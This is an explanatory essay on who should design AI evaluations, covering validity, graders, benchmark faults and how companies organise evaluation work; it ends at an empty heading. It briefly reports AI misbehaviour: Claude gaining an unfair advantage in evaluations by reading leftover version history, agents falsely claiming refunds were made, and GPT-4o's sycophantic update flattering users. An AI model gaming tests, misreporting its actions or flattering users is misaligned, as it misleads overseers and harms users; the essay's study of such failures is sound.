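# Who should write AI evaluations: researchers, designers or specialist teams

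## What an evaluation consists of and who can write it

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks given to an AI system, with a rule for scoring what it does. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a product is ready, researchers use them to compare models, and governments have begun to rely on them in regulation. An evaluation becomes a benchmark when many groups adopt it as a shared standard. A model's score depends both on the model and on who decides what the tasks are and what counts as success. The people who make these decisions include researchers who train models, designers who decide how a product should treat its users, practitioners of the field in question, and specialists who mostly write evaluations. Few studies compare these groups directly.

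### A refund evaluation taken apart

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the agent may pay out up to $100 without asking a person. The shop and its numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example in Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

In one *item*, or task, the agent deals with an angry customer who bought a $60 kettle twelve days ago and received it broken. A second language model plays the customer. The item includes a small database that holds the order. Its success criterion is that the database shows a $60 refund and a closed ticket at the end. In another item, the same customer complains on day 45, when the agent should refuse a refund. The shop has 20 items like these.

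A *grader* scores each attempt. It can be code, another model or a person, and one item may have several graders. In Anthropic's version, code checks whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, and whether the conversation stayed within ten turns. Code is poor at judging tone, so a model reads the conversation against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. The three criteria in Anthropic's rubric are that the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up.

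The *harness* is the software that runs the items, records the outputs and adds up the scores. Mistakes in it can change results. For example, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts. The *transcript* is the full record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. It can differ from what happened. An agent may write that a refund is on its way when the database holds no refund, and a grader that checks only what the agent wrote would pass it.

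### Five jobs

Building and using such a test involves at least five jobs, roughly in this order.

1. Define the construct, which is the ability or behaviour that the score is supposed to stand for. "Handles refunds well" could mean applying the policy correctly, or it could mean sending customers away satisfied. An agent can manage either without the other.
2. Write the items. Someone picks the kettle, the date and the customer's mood, and decides how many of the 20 cases call for a refusal.
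3. Write the grader, with its rubric. Someone decides what empathy looks like in a chat window, and whether a correct refund with a curt message passes.
4. Review the result. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a good item is that two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict of pass or fail. It also recommends a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, as proof that the item is solvable.
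5. Run the evaluation and report the score.

The last job takes judgement, because whoever writes the report must choose which figures to give. Suppose the agent passes an item on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It then has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three times in a row, and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of passing at least once in three attempts. The 98% would be fair for a tool whose user can try again and keep the best result. A shop needs a figure closer to the 42%, because each customer expects the agent to work the first time.

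*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) divides the work differently. Drawing on interviews with more than twenty policymakers, developers, users and researchers, it identifies five stages in a benchmark's life: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. This scheme is useful for checking a benchmark's quality, and one of its 46 criteria is the involvement of domain experts. It is less useful for deciding who should do what, because the design stage alone includes choosing the construct, linking it to the task and validating the grader.

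Different people can do these jobs. At the shop, the head of customer service might define good handling, support staff might supply items from old tickets, an engineer might write the database check, a designer might write the rubric for tone, and a colleague who did none of this work might review the evaluation. If one person does several jobs, some combinations are riskier than others. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) advises that the person who designed an evaluation should not be one of the people who judge its outputs, because prior expectations may bias the judgement.

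### What a score means, and how it misleads

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early test theory treated a test as valid for whatever it predicted. That works for a test of typing speed, but attributes such as intelligence have no single outcome to check against, so Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity for them in 1955.

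*Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into parts to show where that interpretation can fail. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Anyone who uses the score to claim that a model can reason is assuming that the metric measures success at the task and that the task tests the phenomenon.

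Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Similarly, the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted in Petersen's *Validity* (2024), tie validity to the proposed uses of a test. It therefore makes little sense to call an evaluation valid without saying what it is valid for. The shop's score, for example, might be decent evidence that the agent applies a written policy to simple cases, but poor evidence that it could work unsupervised through the Christmas rush.

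*Reliability* is how far a score would repeat with other raters, other runs or comparable items. Suppose the shop's agent passes 15 of its 20 items. With 20 fresh items of the same kind, chance alone would typically move the count by about two in either direction, so a score of 65% or 85% would be unsurprising. More items would narrow that range, but the score still might not measure what the shop thinks it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is meant to measure. This affects who should write the evaluation, because a statistician can spot an unreliable score from the numbers, but it probably takes someone who knows refunds to notice which kind of refund is missing.

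Messick named two ways for a score to mislead. In one, *construct under-representation*, the test leaves out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bars calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That is sensible for a school contest, but a model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models had trouble with. The score becomes misleading when someone else reuses the problems to support a broader claim.

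*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. One example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service. Some of its airline items are deliberately impossible, such as when a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the booking database unchanged, but so does an empty response. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that a trivial agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline items in the original version, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since made fixes to the airline items. A Princeton leaderboard, according to its *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the original 50, having dropped those with wrong answer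 keys, ambiguous wording and similar faults.

If all 20 items in the imaginary shop's test call for a refund, the test is too narrow, and an agent that refunds everybody gets full marks. If the shop fixes this by making ten of them refusals but checks only the database, an agent that does nothing scores 50%. The test needs both the refusals and a grader that checks for an explanation to the customer.

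What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called the issue "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of a broader "mathematical power" should measure. The same applies to politeness at the shop. A rubric line about empathy contaminates the score if the construct is compliance with policy, but leaving it out makes the test too narrow if the construct is good service. The person who writes the rubric cannot settle this alone, because it depends on how the construct is defined, which is the first job on the list.

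### The candidates

*Model developers*, the researchers and engineers who train or tune the model, know how it usually behaves and can build a harness without help. They tend not to know what failure looks like in other fields. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot presumably ran on a GPT model with strong scores on general benchmarks, which would hardly have predicted the error. Someone who went through the airline's policy line by line, trying to make the chatbot break each rule, might have found it. Developers also have a stake in the result, which raises a separate question of independence.

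*Designers*, including user researchers, know what the product is for and how people react to it. Anthropic holds that the people closest to product requirements and users are best placed to define success, and it encourages product managers and even salespeople to contribute items with the help of a coding agent, which Anthropic sells. Its guide cites Descript, a video-editing company whose product team set the criteria for its model graders. Descript built its evaluations around three demands: that the agent not break things, that it do what the user asked, and that it do it well. Designers already do this work. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate products built on language models, four were designers and four were software engineers. The interviewers chose their sample for variety, so it doesn't show how common this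 is or how well designers do it. Designers are not usually trained in sampling and measurement.

*Domain experts*, such as physicians, lawyers or the shop's own support staff, know the limits of an acceptable answer. They can do more than supply questions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of one chatbot project, looked at teaching consultants whose work included designing rubrics, reviewing outputs and calibrating the criteria. But an expert in teaching may not know how a language model fails, or what happens when a machine applies a loosely worded criterion a thousand times. Experts' time is also expensive.

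*Evaluation specialists* bring measurement skills that the others are short of and experience of how earlier tests went wrong. But no specialist knows every field, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluation designers with limited knowledge may fall back on generalist tests that miss the subtle requirements of critical sectors. Saxon and colleagues make the fullest case for a separate profession, which they call model metrology. They note that scientists built their own microscopes until the work required more skill with glass than they had, and specialists took over. Their argument rests on this analogy, not on a comparison of tests by different authors. They also hold that only domain experts can supply useful constraints, and that the specialists would build the tools that turn those constraints into tests.

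*Outside bodies* differ from the other categories because they are defined by employer rather than skill. A government institute, a university group or a contractor has less stake in the model's success, and usually less access to the product and its users. It still needs its own domain experts and specialists.

### From shared tasks to in-house teams

Splitting these jobs among different people is an old practice. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) traces modern benchmarking to the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a "common task framework" for speech recognition and machine translation. Under this framework, competing groups worked on the same data and accepted the same scoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency,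 ran many of the evaluations that followed. Its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began in 1992 as a contest for search systems. According to NIST's *About TREC*, NIST supplies the documents and questions, participants run their own systems, and NIST judges the results.

Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* (1993) describes how the first round divided the work further. Real users of a retrieval system wrote the topics, each with a statement of what would make a document relevant, which was effectively a rubric. Twenty-five systems took part. NIST pooled the top 100 documents from each system's results, and human assessors judged the pool. Each topic had a single assessor, which kept the judgments consistent but made them depend on one person's idea of relevance. System builders still had some part in the evaluation, since the programme committee had members from industry and academia as well as government.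 By NIST's account, search systems became about twice as effective in the first six years, though nobody can say how much of that the evaluation caused. The model continued in later work. NIST's *Past Projects* lists a machine translation series from 2000 to 2015, a DARPA translation programme for which NIST was the "independent evaluator", and work for DARPA that ran until 2025.

As language models became general-purpose, machine-learning researchers increasingly wrote the tests themselves. Saxon and colleagues compare the result to astronomy in the early 17th century, when one community both studied the object and built the instruments. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that the most common source of items was the authors themselves. 43% of the benchmarks included new items their authors had created, and nearly as many reused data from existing benchmarks. The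 common task framework had served narrow problems such as transcribing speech, where the task is nearly the same thing as the construct being measured. Researchers now used similar contests to support broader claims about reasoning or understanding, which differ more from the tasks used to test them.

More recently, AI companies have set up their own evaluation teams. Anthropic reports that the most effective of several arrangements it tried was to have dedicated teams own the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams write most of the items and run the evaluations. This is one company's account of its own practice. As in TREC, people who know how the system will be used write the items and people who know measurement maintain the infrastructure, but at Anthropic they all work for the company whose model is being tested.

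## How organisations divide the work, and the case for each arrangement

There are at least five ways to organise the work. Anthropic splits it between a central team and everyone else. Elsewhere, the researchers who train a model write its tests, alone or with designers, or a separate in-house unit does the testing. Some researchers want an independent profession to take over much of the job. The evidence on all five arrangements consists of arguments, job adverts and companies' accounts of their own practice. No controlled study seems to have had differently organised teams test the same construct and then checked whose scores better predict how the model behaves in use. The adverts need particular care because they show whom a company hoped to hire, and those people may have ended up doing something else.

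### Model developers write their own tests

It makes sense to let researchers who train models build the tests they use. A researcher who wants to know whether yesterday's change helped may run the same test dozens of times in a week, and will soon notice if it is slow, noisy or wrong. *Successful language model evals*, by Jason Wei, describes what such researchers look for. Wei made two evaluations that several leading AI companies have used, and he counts an evaluation as successful if breakthrough papers use it and the research community trusts it.

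Wei thinks most unsuccessful evaluations make at least one of seven mistakes. Five concern the measurement itself. With too few items, scores fluctuate between checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training), so he recommends at least 1,000. Errors in the answer key destroy trust in the evaluation. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering set, once the key was more likely than GPT-4 to be wrong when the two disagreed. Faulty grading also destroys trust. The task may also be too trivial to support any conclusion about a model's intelligence, or so easy that models soon have no room to improve. The other two mistakes make an evaluation inconvenient to use. He thought the first version of HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, had too many metrics. He found BIG-Bench, another large collection, informative but so hard to run that it never became widely used.

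The BIG-Bench example shows a weakness of this arrangement, since researchers passed over an informative test because it was a chore. Wei also can't think of a great evaluation without a single-number score. One number helps compare checkpoints, but the shop in the refund example would want to know separately whether its agent pays correctly and whether it treats people decently. He in effect defines success as adoption, but researchers can adopt a test that measures the wrong thing.

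To get his evaluations adopted, Wei offers to run them on other people's models, because those whose models do well will promote the tests. He advises winning over managers, who can tell their staff to use a test. He once made a benchmark of histopathology images, which got 40 citations and no attention outside medical image analysis. He has also noticed that groups of PhDs will care about mathematics, code and physics, while engineers from product backgrounds have treated LMSYS, a site where users vote between two models' answers, as the gold standard. If he is right, test writers' backgrounds partly determine what the field counts as progress.

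His minimum of 1,000 items is far above the 20 to 50 that Anthropic suggests starting with, which are drawn from real failures. The two recommendations suit effects of different sizes. With a pass rate near 50%, chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 items and about 7 points on 50. A researcher tuning a model may be looking for a gain of one or two points, whereas an early fix to a new agent often has an obvious effect.

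In OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* advert, the people who build evaluations belong to the group that trains the company's agents. They create environments in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and they also measure what the model can do. Earlier holders of the role built SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs. The group helps decide what goes into a major training run and then measures whether the run worked. This is probably the fastest arrangement for evaluation, but the same people can end up setting the target, training the model towards it and reporting how close it came.

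Saxon and colleagues think the incentives are wrong throughout the research community. Academics want citations, and companies want to show that their latest product is better. In the short term, a well-promoted benchmark that models will soon master serves both aims just as well as a careful one, and it is much easier to make. Saxon and colleagues expect the known faults of benchmarks to persist as long as model researchers are the main people building them.

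Evaluation research is unusually easy to start, which can hide how hard it is to do well. If building an evaluation is scientific research, a small share of evaluations should be worth far more than the rest, as in other sciences. Each arbitrary design choice gives the author another chance to get the result she wanted. A test with a single pass mark is informative only while models score near that mark. A safety evaluation may achieve little if nobody has decided what to do when a model fails it. Skill at training models is weak evidence of skill at testing them, though this doesn't mean that model developers write worse tests than other people.

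### Designers inside the research organisation

In *The Second Half*, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues that evaluation is becoming more important than training, and that researchers will need to think more like product managers. A company can also hire people who already think that way and have them work alongside the researchers.

At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend time with each new model before launch, in what staff call "vibe checks", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The best documented case is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, even though some of these testers had said that it felt slightly off. The standard evaluations had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for launch decisions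 tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release and later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The episode is a good argument for giving designers a part in writing the tests, because vague unease carried little weight against good scores. It is a weaker argument for relying on their judgement alone. The testers had not flagged sycophancy as such, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also gives no figures on how often such unease turns out to be unfounded. If testers feel uneasy before every other launch, a company can't hold back the model each time. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let qualitative signals block a launch even when the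 A/B results look good.

OpenAI's job adverts give a mixed picture of who turns such judgements into tests. In its *Model Designer* advert, the company asks for exceptional taste, creativity and writing skill, and for ideas about collecting good data, but doesn't mention writing evaluations. A designer who works closely with researchers to "understand, predict, and design model behavior" may well write some, but the advert isn't evidence that they do.

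Evaluations are central to the *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role that OpenAI advertised for its Model Behavior team in June 2025. The new hire "will create evals to guide the research organization". The company describes the team as a mixture of "tastemakers", designers, product managers and researchers. It wanted someone with artistic, design or product experience as well as research ability and extensive experience with large machine-learning codebases, so few working designers would have qualified.

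In August 2025 OpenAI told staff that the team behind ChatGPT's personality, by then about 14 researchers, would join the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to AI News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025). That October OpenAI advertised for an engineer to build evaluations of model behaviour that could block a launch, and asked for experience with evaluation systems and data pipelines.

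In 2026, OpenAI advertised two roles that include building evaluations but call for different backgrounds. The *Agent Post-Training, Personality* role involves turning qualitative judgements about a model's behaviour into evaluations and graders, and OpenAI accepts a background in behavioural science or human-computer interaction as readily as one in machine learning. For the newer *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role, on a team working on personality in ChatGPT, it wants machine-learning engineers and doesn't mention design. So OpenAI wants evaluations informed by taste, but it mostly advertises for technically trained people to write them.

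Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* makes a broader case for user researchers, who study how people work with a product. One of its examples is an agent that flags problems with sales orders. The first test scenarios assumed that each problem affects a single order, which kept the data tidy. In real companies, people usually handle several linked orders, and one approval triggers others. An agent could have passed the original test without facing the trade-offs that make the work difficult.

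In another example, a team building a conversational product treated longer sessions as a sign of success. Interviews and observation showed that people with long sessions were often confused and kept rephrasing the same question. The team switched to measuring whether users completed their tasks, and within two sprints (short cycles of development work) repeat queries fell by nearly a third. Microsoft Design gives no comparison group for this figure, and it is arguing for its own profession. The examples are still useful because both teams were measuring the wrong thing, and more data of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

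Microsoft Design answers the common complaint that user research takes too long by saying that a team can test a concept on a handful of users in an afternoon. It describes one such test that caught a misunderstanding about approvals and saved weeks of redesign. These tests are quick, but a handful of users can only show that a kind of case exists. Whoever writes the evaluation also needs to know how common that kind of case is before deciding how many items to give it.

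### Two kinds of experience

An "experienced designer" of evaluations could have long experience of the thing being tested or of building tests. OpenAI's vibe-checkers have the first kind. They have absorbed the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and they notice when a model departs from it. Anthropic seeks the second kind in its *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* advert, which lists a background in psychometrics or experimental psychology as an advantage. People in those fields know how to build a measurement whatever its subject.

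An evaluation writer with only one kind of experience will tend to make a particular kind of mistake. A support agent with twenty years' experience could write realistic refund cases but grade them by a standard that only she can apply. A psychometrician who has never worked in a shop could produce 1,000 consistently graded cases of a situation that rarely occurs.

In its *User Researcher, AI Evaluations* advert, the software company Notion explicitly gives evaluation writing to someone from the design side, which OpenAI does not do in its Model Designer advert. Notion wants at least five years of user research in industry, and programming is optional. The researcher would turn soft expectations such as trust and tone into scoring rules that different teams can apply consistently, and check automated graders against human judgement.

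### A platform team, with items from everyone else

The most fully described example of the split that Anthropic recommends is at Notion, which makes an app for documents, notes and databases. Anthropic doesn't describe the other approaches it tried or how it judged them, but it does give a reason for having product teams write the items. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently what the agent should do in an awkward case, and writing a test forces them to settle it. Anthropic thinks evaluations should be as routine for product teams as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their own code.

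At Notion, one group maintains the evaluation framework and every team owns its own evaluations. Sarah Sachs, who manages the company's evaluation team, described this arrangement in an interview for Latent Space's *Notion's Token Town*. The group that maintains the framework, which she runs, has about 50 people working on core AI capabilities and infrastructure. Another 30 to 40 people work on how the AI appears in particular products. Many of the teams' evaluations run nightly or whenever someone changes the code, and an AI agent alerts a team to the major failures. In Notion's *Software Engineer, AI Dev Velocity* advert, the platform engineers' task is to make evaluations "easy to create, cheap to run, and hard to ignore".

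This arrangement suits a company where anyone may build a feature. When an engineer on Notion's database team wanted AI-generated cover images, the company let him build the feature and helped him with evaluation. A small central group responsible for every such project would soon be overloaded. Ownership also matters when a supplier retires a model and Notion has to move its features to a new one, because each team's tests show what has broken.

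Sachs complains that people talk about "evals" as if they were all one thing, and according to Latent Space, she distinguishes three kinds. Regression tests check that existing features still work, and a change to the code must pass them at a set rate, with some allowance for randomness. Launch tests score a new feature by category, and it might need to succeed on 80% or 90% of the user journeys in each category before release. Notion calls the third kind frontier or headroom evaluations, and wants them to be hard enough that models pass only about 30% of the tasks.

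Notion added the hard tests because its older ones had become too easy. AI companies send it versions of unreleased models for comment, and with the older tests it could say little except that a new one was no worse. Three people now work full-time on the hard tests: a data scientist, an evaluation engineer and a "model behavior engineer". The project is called Notion's Last Exam, after the academic benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Sachs says model companies have changed which version they released because of Notion's feedback, which concerns office work more than coding.

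The role of model behavior engineer began at Notion as "data specialist", when co-founder Simon Last needed someone to go through spreadsheets of outputs and mark them good or bad. The early hires included a linguistics PhD dropout and a new graduate, and Last later used a whiteboard to teach the group how to use the code-sharing site GitHub. Model behavior engineers now mostly build agents that write evaluations or act as graders. Sachs describes the job as a mix of data scientist, product manager and prompt engineer, and insists that it is a separate career path that does not require an engineering background. Notion's *Model Behavior Engineer* advert lists duties including designing evaluation strategies, building datasets and running the tests. The company suggests backgrounds in engineering, product, data science, research or consulting, and no longer mentions linguistics.

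Linguists are trained to judge language closely but have no special knowledge of office work or test statistics. Notion seems to have hired them for their eye for detail and let them learn the rest. It believes this worked, although it has published no comparison with tests that engineers wrote.

A drawback of this arrangement is that teams have to coordinate. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* described meetings or workshops in which teams had to negotiate what they were measuring. Without that work, teams risk measuring different things and getting results that nobody can act on. Each team also tests its own features and has its own deadlines, so a team in a hurry can write easy items. A company that tests feature by feature could also easily miss failures that don't belong to any one team. Sycophancy at OpenAI, for example, may have come from several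 changes that each looked beneficial on its own.

### An in-house unit with its own reporting line

Companies already have separate teams to check some kinds of work. They have quality assurance departments, security teams that attack the company's own systems, and, in banks, staff who review the risk models that others build. Any company that deploys AI could also have a separate evaluation team, whose head doesn't report to the people who deploy it.

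There are four reasons to have a specialist evaluation team. First, good evaluations are valuable. Any competitor can rent the same model, but it can't easily copy tests built from years of a company's own cases, so it is worth having people whose main job is to extend those tests. Second, evaluation is harder than it looks and suffers when people do it as an afterthought. Third, it needs an unusual mix of skills, including statistics, knowledge of the field and the customer, operations, risk management and sometimes compliance. Fourth, teams told to show that their AI project works are liable to fool themselves, and a bad evaluation can make a deployment look far more successful than it is. A team that doesn't share their targets has less reason to accept misleading results.

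The first three reasons support having a dedicated team, which could be a platform team like Anthropic's. Only the worry about self-deception supports a separate reporting line. The case for separate reporting therefore depends on how much having a stake in the result distorts evaluations, and on whether a different boss is enough to prevent that distortion when the employer is the same.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that specialist teams outside the model development team carry out manual red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The specialists pass only high-level findings back to the developers. Google doesn't explain this restriction, but it stops developers from simply training the model to handle the exact prompts that made it fail. The disadvantage is that developers learn less about what went wrong.

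OpenAI, by contrast, placed its safety teams under a single head of research and safety in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

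The same disagreement returned in August over Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). With one central team, somebody can see all the risks together, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. But a central team's warnings can also be filed and not acted on, and the people writing them may not work closely with the models. The Next Web points out that OpenAI still slowed the development of a model in early August, after finding that its cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. These teams did more than write evaluations, so the cases are more relevant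 to whom evaluators should report to than to the quality of their tests.

When evaluators get involved may matter as much as which team they belong to. One practitioner in *Results-Actionability Gap* described trying to be in the room when colleagues first conceive a product, to avoid "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". A separate unit could do this if its members worked beside the product team day to day but reported to someone else. They would also need to maintain good working relationships with people whose launch they might have to stop.

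### A separate profession

Saxon and colleagues would go further and have a profession of model metrologists build the tools. Each test would cover one well-defined task, generate fresh cases every time, and run on a customer's own model and rules with little setup. For the airline chatbot that invented a discount, an expert would write down the rules that the bot must not break. A second language model would then play awkward customers, such as a child pulling a prank or a panicked traveller stranded at an airport, so nobody would have to write every conversation by hand. Code would check the bot's replies against the rules.

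This fits the parts of a job that people can state as rules, such as the shop's $100 limit, but would work less well for empathy. Saxon and colleagues accept that the real standard for general-purpose chat is what people prefer, which is expensive to measure and hard to reproduce.

They think the profession already exists in scattered form. Since 2006, machine translation researchers have held a yearly contest that tests both translation systems and the metrics used to score them. Some of those researchers work mainly on the metrics and are in effect metrologists. But useful techniques tend to stay in the field that invented them. For instance, researchers who generate images from text have intricate methods for checking whether a picture meets each requirement in a prompt, and people in other fields rarely hear of them. Shared conferences and journals could help spread such techniques even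 if nobody founded a profession.

The comparison with microscopes explains why specialists might appear, but it has limits. A microscope maker can check a lens against an object of known size, but no model has a known amount of reasoning that could be used to check a benchmark. Developers can train a model on a published test, whereas publishing a description of a microscope doesn't change the microbes. A company that pays for an evaluation may hope for a good score, unlike a biologist who bought a microscope to see what was there. The history also supports researchers making their own tools, since Saxon and colleagues note that scientists made fundamental discoveries with home-made instruments for centuries.

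They concede that even tests that generate fresh cases will go stale, because developers can learn the quirks of the simulation, so the profession would have to keep renewing its methods. They hope that most customers will eventually buy a standard tool instead of needing a metrologist, as most laboratories now buy a standard microscope. That may be optimistic where the hard part is getting an expert to put the rules into words, because every new customer would have to do that again.

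One prediction in 2024 was that consultants would sell AI evaluations, much as security firms charge companies to attack their systems. This market has begun to form. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, but that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten its independence. More broadly, the paper criticises outside evaluation for depending on the goodwill of a few rich AI companies. Clients can still decide what evaluators may see and publish, even when the evaluators' methods are excellent.

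### Who looks after the tests

Someone has to maintain an evaluation, whoever writes it. Models improve until they pass nearly every item, and then the test no longer shows which model is better. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave models a single attempt at writing code and did not capture the gains on longer tasks. Qodo had to build a new evaluation to measure them.

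When an agent passes nearly all of a set of hard test items, Anthropic moves them into the regression suite to check whether the agent can still do tasks it once struggled with. Someone has to decide when to move items and find new hard ones to replace them. Notion has to do this work regularly because it aims for a 30% pass rate and every better model raises that rate, which may be why it has people working on this full-time.

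Academic authors have less reason to keep fixing a test after publication. They get their credit when the paper comes out, and Wei remarks that the field usually rewards work on evaluations less than work on models. People at another institution, for example, did part of the clean-up of τ-bench's airline items. A company can at least tell a test's named owner to fix it. But if the owner's team is broken up, as may have happened at OpenAI, somebody else has to take over the tests and learn the reasons behind each item, which may never have been written down.

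### The arrangements side by side

Organisations combine these arrangements. Notion has a platform team and is hiring a user researcher to write rubrics. At OpenAI, researchers build evaluations and designers check models by hand. The entries below are judgements based on the cases above, and a well-run example of any arrangement could contradict them.

| Arrangement | Knowledge | Incentives | Speed | Upkeep |
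|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers write their own | Strong on models, weak on most fields of use | Want to show progress and have others adopt the test | Fastest during training | Good while the test guides research, poor afterwards |
| Designers in the research organisation | Strong on users, variable on measurement | Care how the product feels, but share its launch date | Quick for spot checks, slower for user studies | Depends on someone turning judgements into repeatable tests |
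| Platform team, with items from everyone else | Broad, if product teams and experts contribute | Each team tests its own work | Fast once the tools exist | Clear owners for both tools and items |
| In-house unit with its own reporting line | Broad, but further from the model and product | Free of deployment targets, but has the same employer | Slower, unless its members sit with the product team | Steady, if the unit survives reorganisations |
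| Separate profession | Strong on measurement, needs experts to supply the rules | Depends on who pays | Slow for a custom test, fast with a standard tool | Shared tools, but each customer must keep its rules current |

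## Deciding what to measure

Whichever arrangement an organisation picks, somebody has to turn a vague aim into something a test can score. Two people who agree that "the model should be helpful" can still grade the same conversation differently. Suppose a customer asks the imaginary shop's agent for a refund on day 31. One colleague thinks a helpful agent would explain the 30-day limit kindly and refuse. Another thinks it would pass the case to a manager who can make an exception. Neither has made a mistake, because nobody has yet defined "helpful".

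### From an aim to a definition

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level procedure for deciding what to measure, which the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to observable signs. *Instruments* are the graders, guidelines and scoring rules that apply the definition, and *measurements* are the resulting scores.

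People can have quite different aims when they measure the same background concept. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. One test is unlikely to serve both a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model will be in one application and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model with people.

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of a chatbot that produces text demeaning to social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take a definition from earlier research, which covers text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two readers could still disagree about many sentences, so they next search fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns readers can point to, such as comparing a group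 to an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an *indicator*, and the score is the sum of these counts.

Choosing how to add up a score is also a decision about meaning. If every comparison counts equally, an output that compares people to a disease once scores lower than one that compares them to furniture twice. Someone who belongs to the group may think the disease comparison should score higher.

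Wallach and colleagues make defining what to measure a separate stage, before anyone writes a grader, partly because this affects who can take part. Policymakers, users and members of affected groups can argue about a written definition. They might point out that it leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Few of them could find the same omission in a classifier's code.

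If nobody writes down a precise definition of what a test measures, the people working on it supply their own. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one, and they could reach different answers.

For the invented shop, the steps might look like this. The right-hand column is a judgement.

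| Step | A possible answer at the shop | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The agent should be helpful | The head of customer service, who answers for the result |
| Definition | The customer gets the right outcome under the policy and knows what happens next | The head of customer service, with support staff and some customers |
| Observable signs | The database shows the correct refund, the reply gives a reason, and the customer doesn't have to ask again | Support staff and user researchers, with an engineer who knows what the system records |
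| Situations | Last year's refund tickets, with extra disputes | Support staff for the kinds of case, an evaluation specialist for the sampling |
| Claim | How often the agent would have handled last year's tickets correctly | An evaluation specialist, with whoever will act on the score |

Saying what the construct excludes also helps. Where people disagree about a concept, Bean and colleagues suggest defining what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The shop could rule that flattery doesn't count as help, and neither does an undeserved refund, however much it pleases the customer.

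### Which situations count

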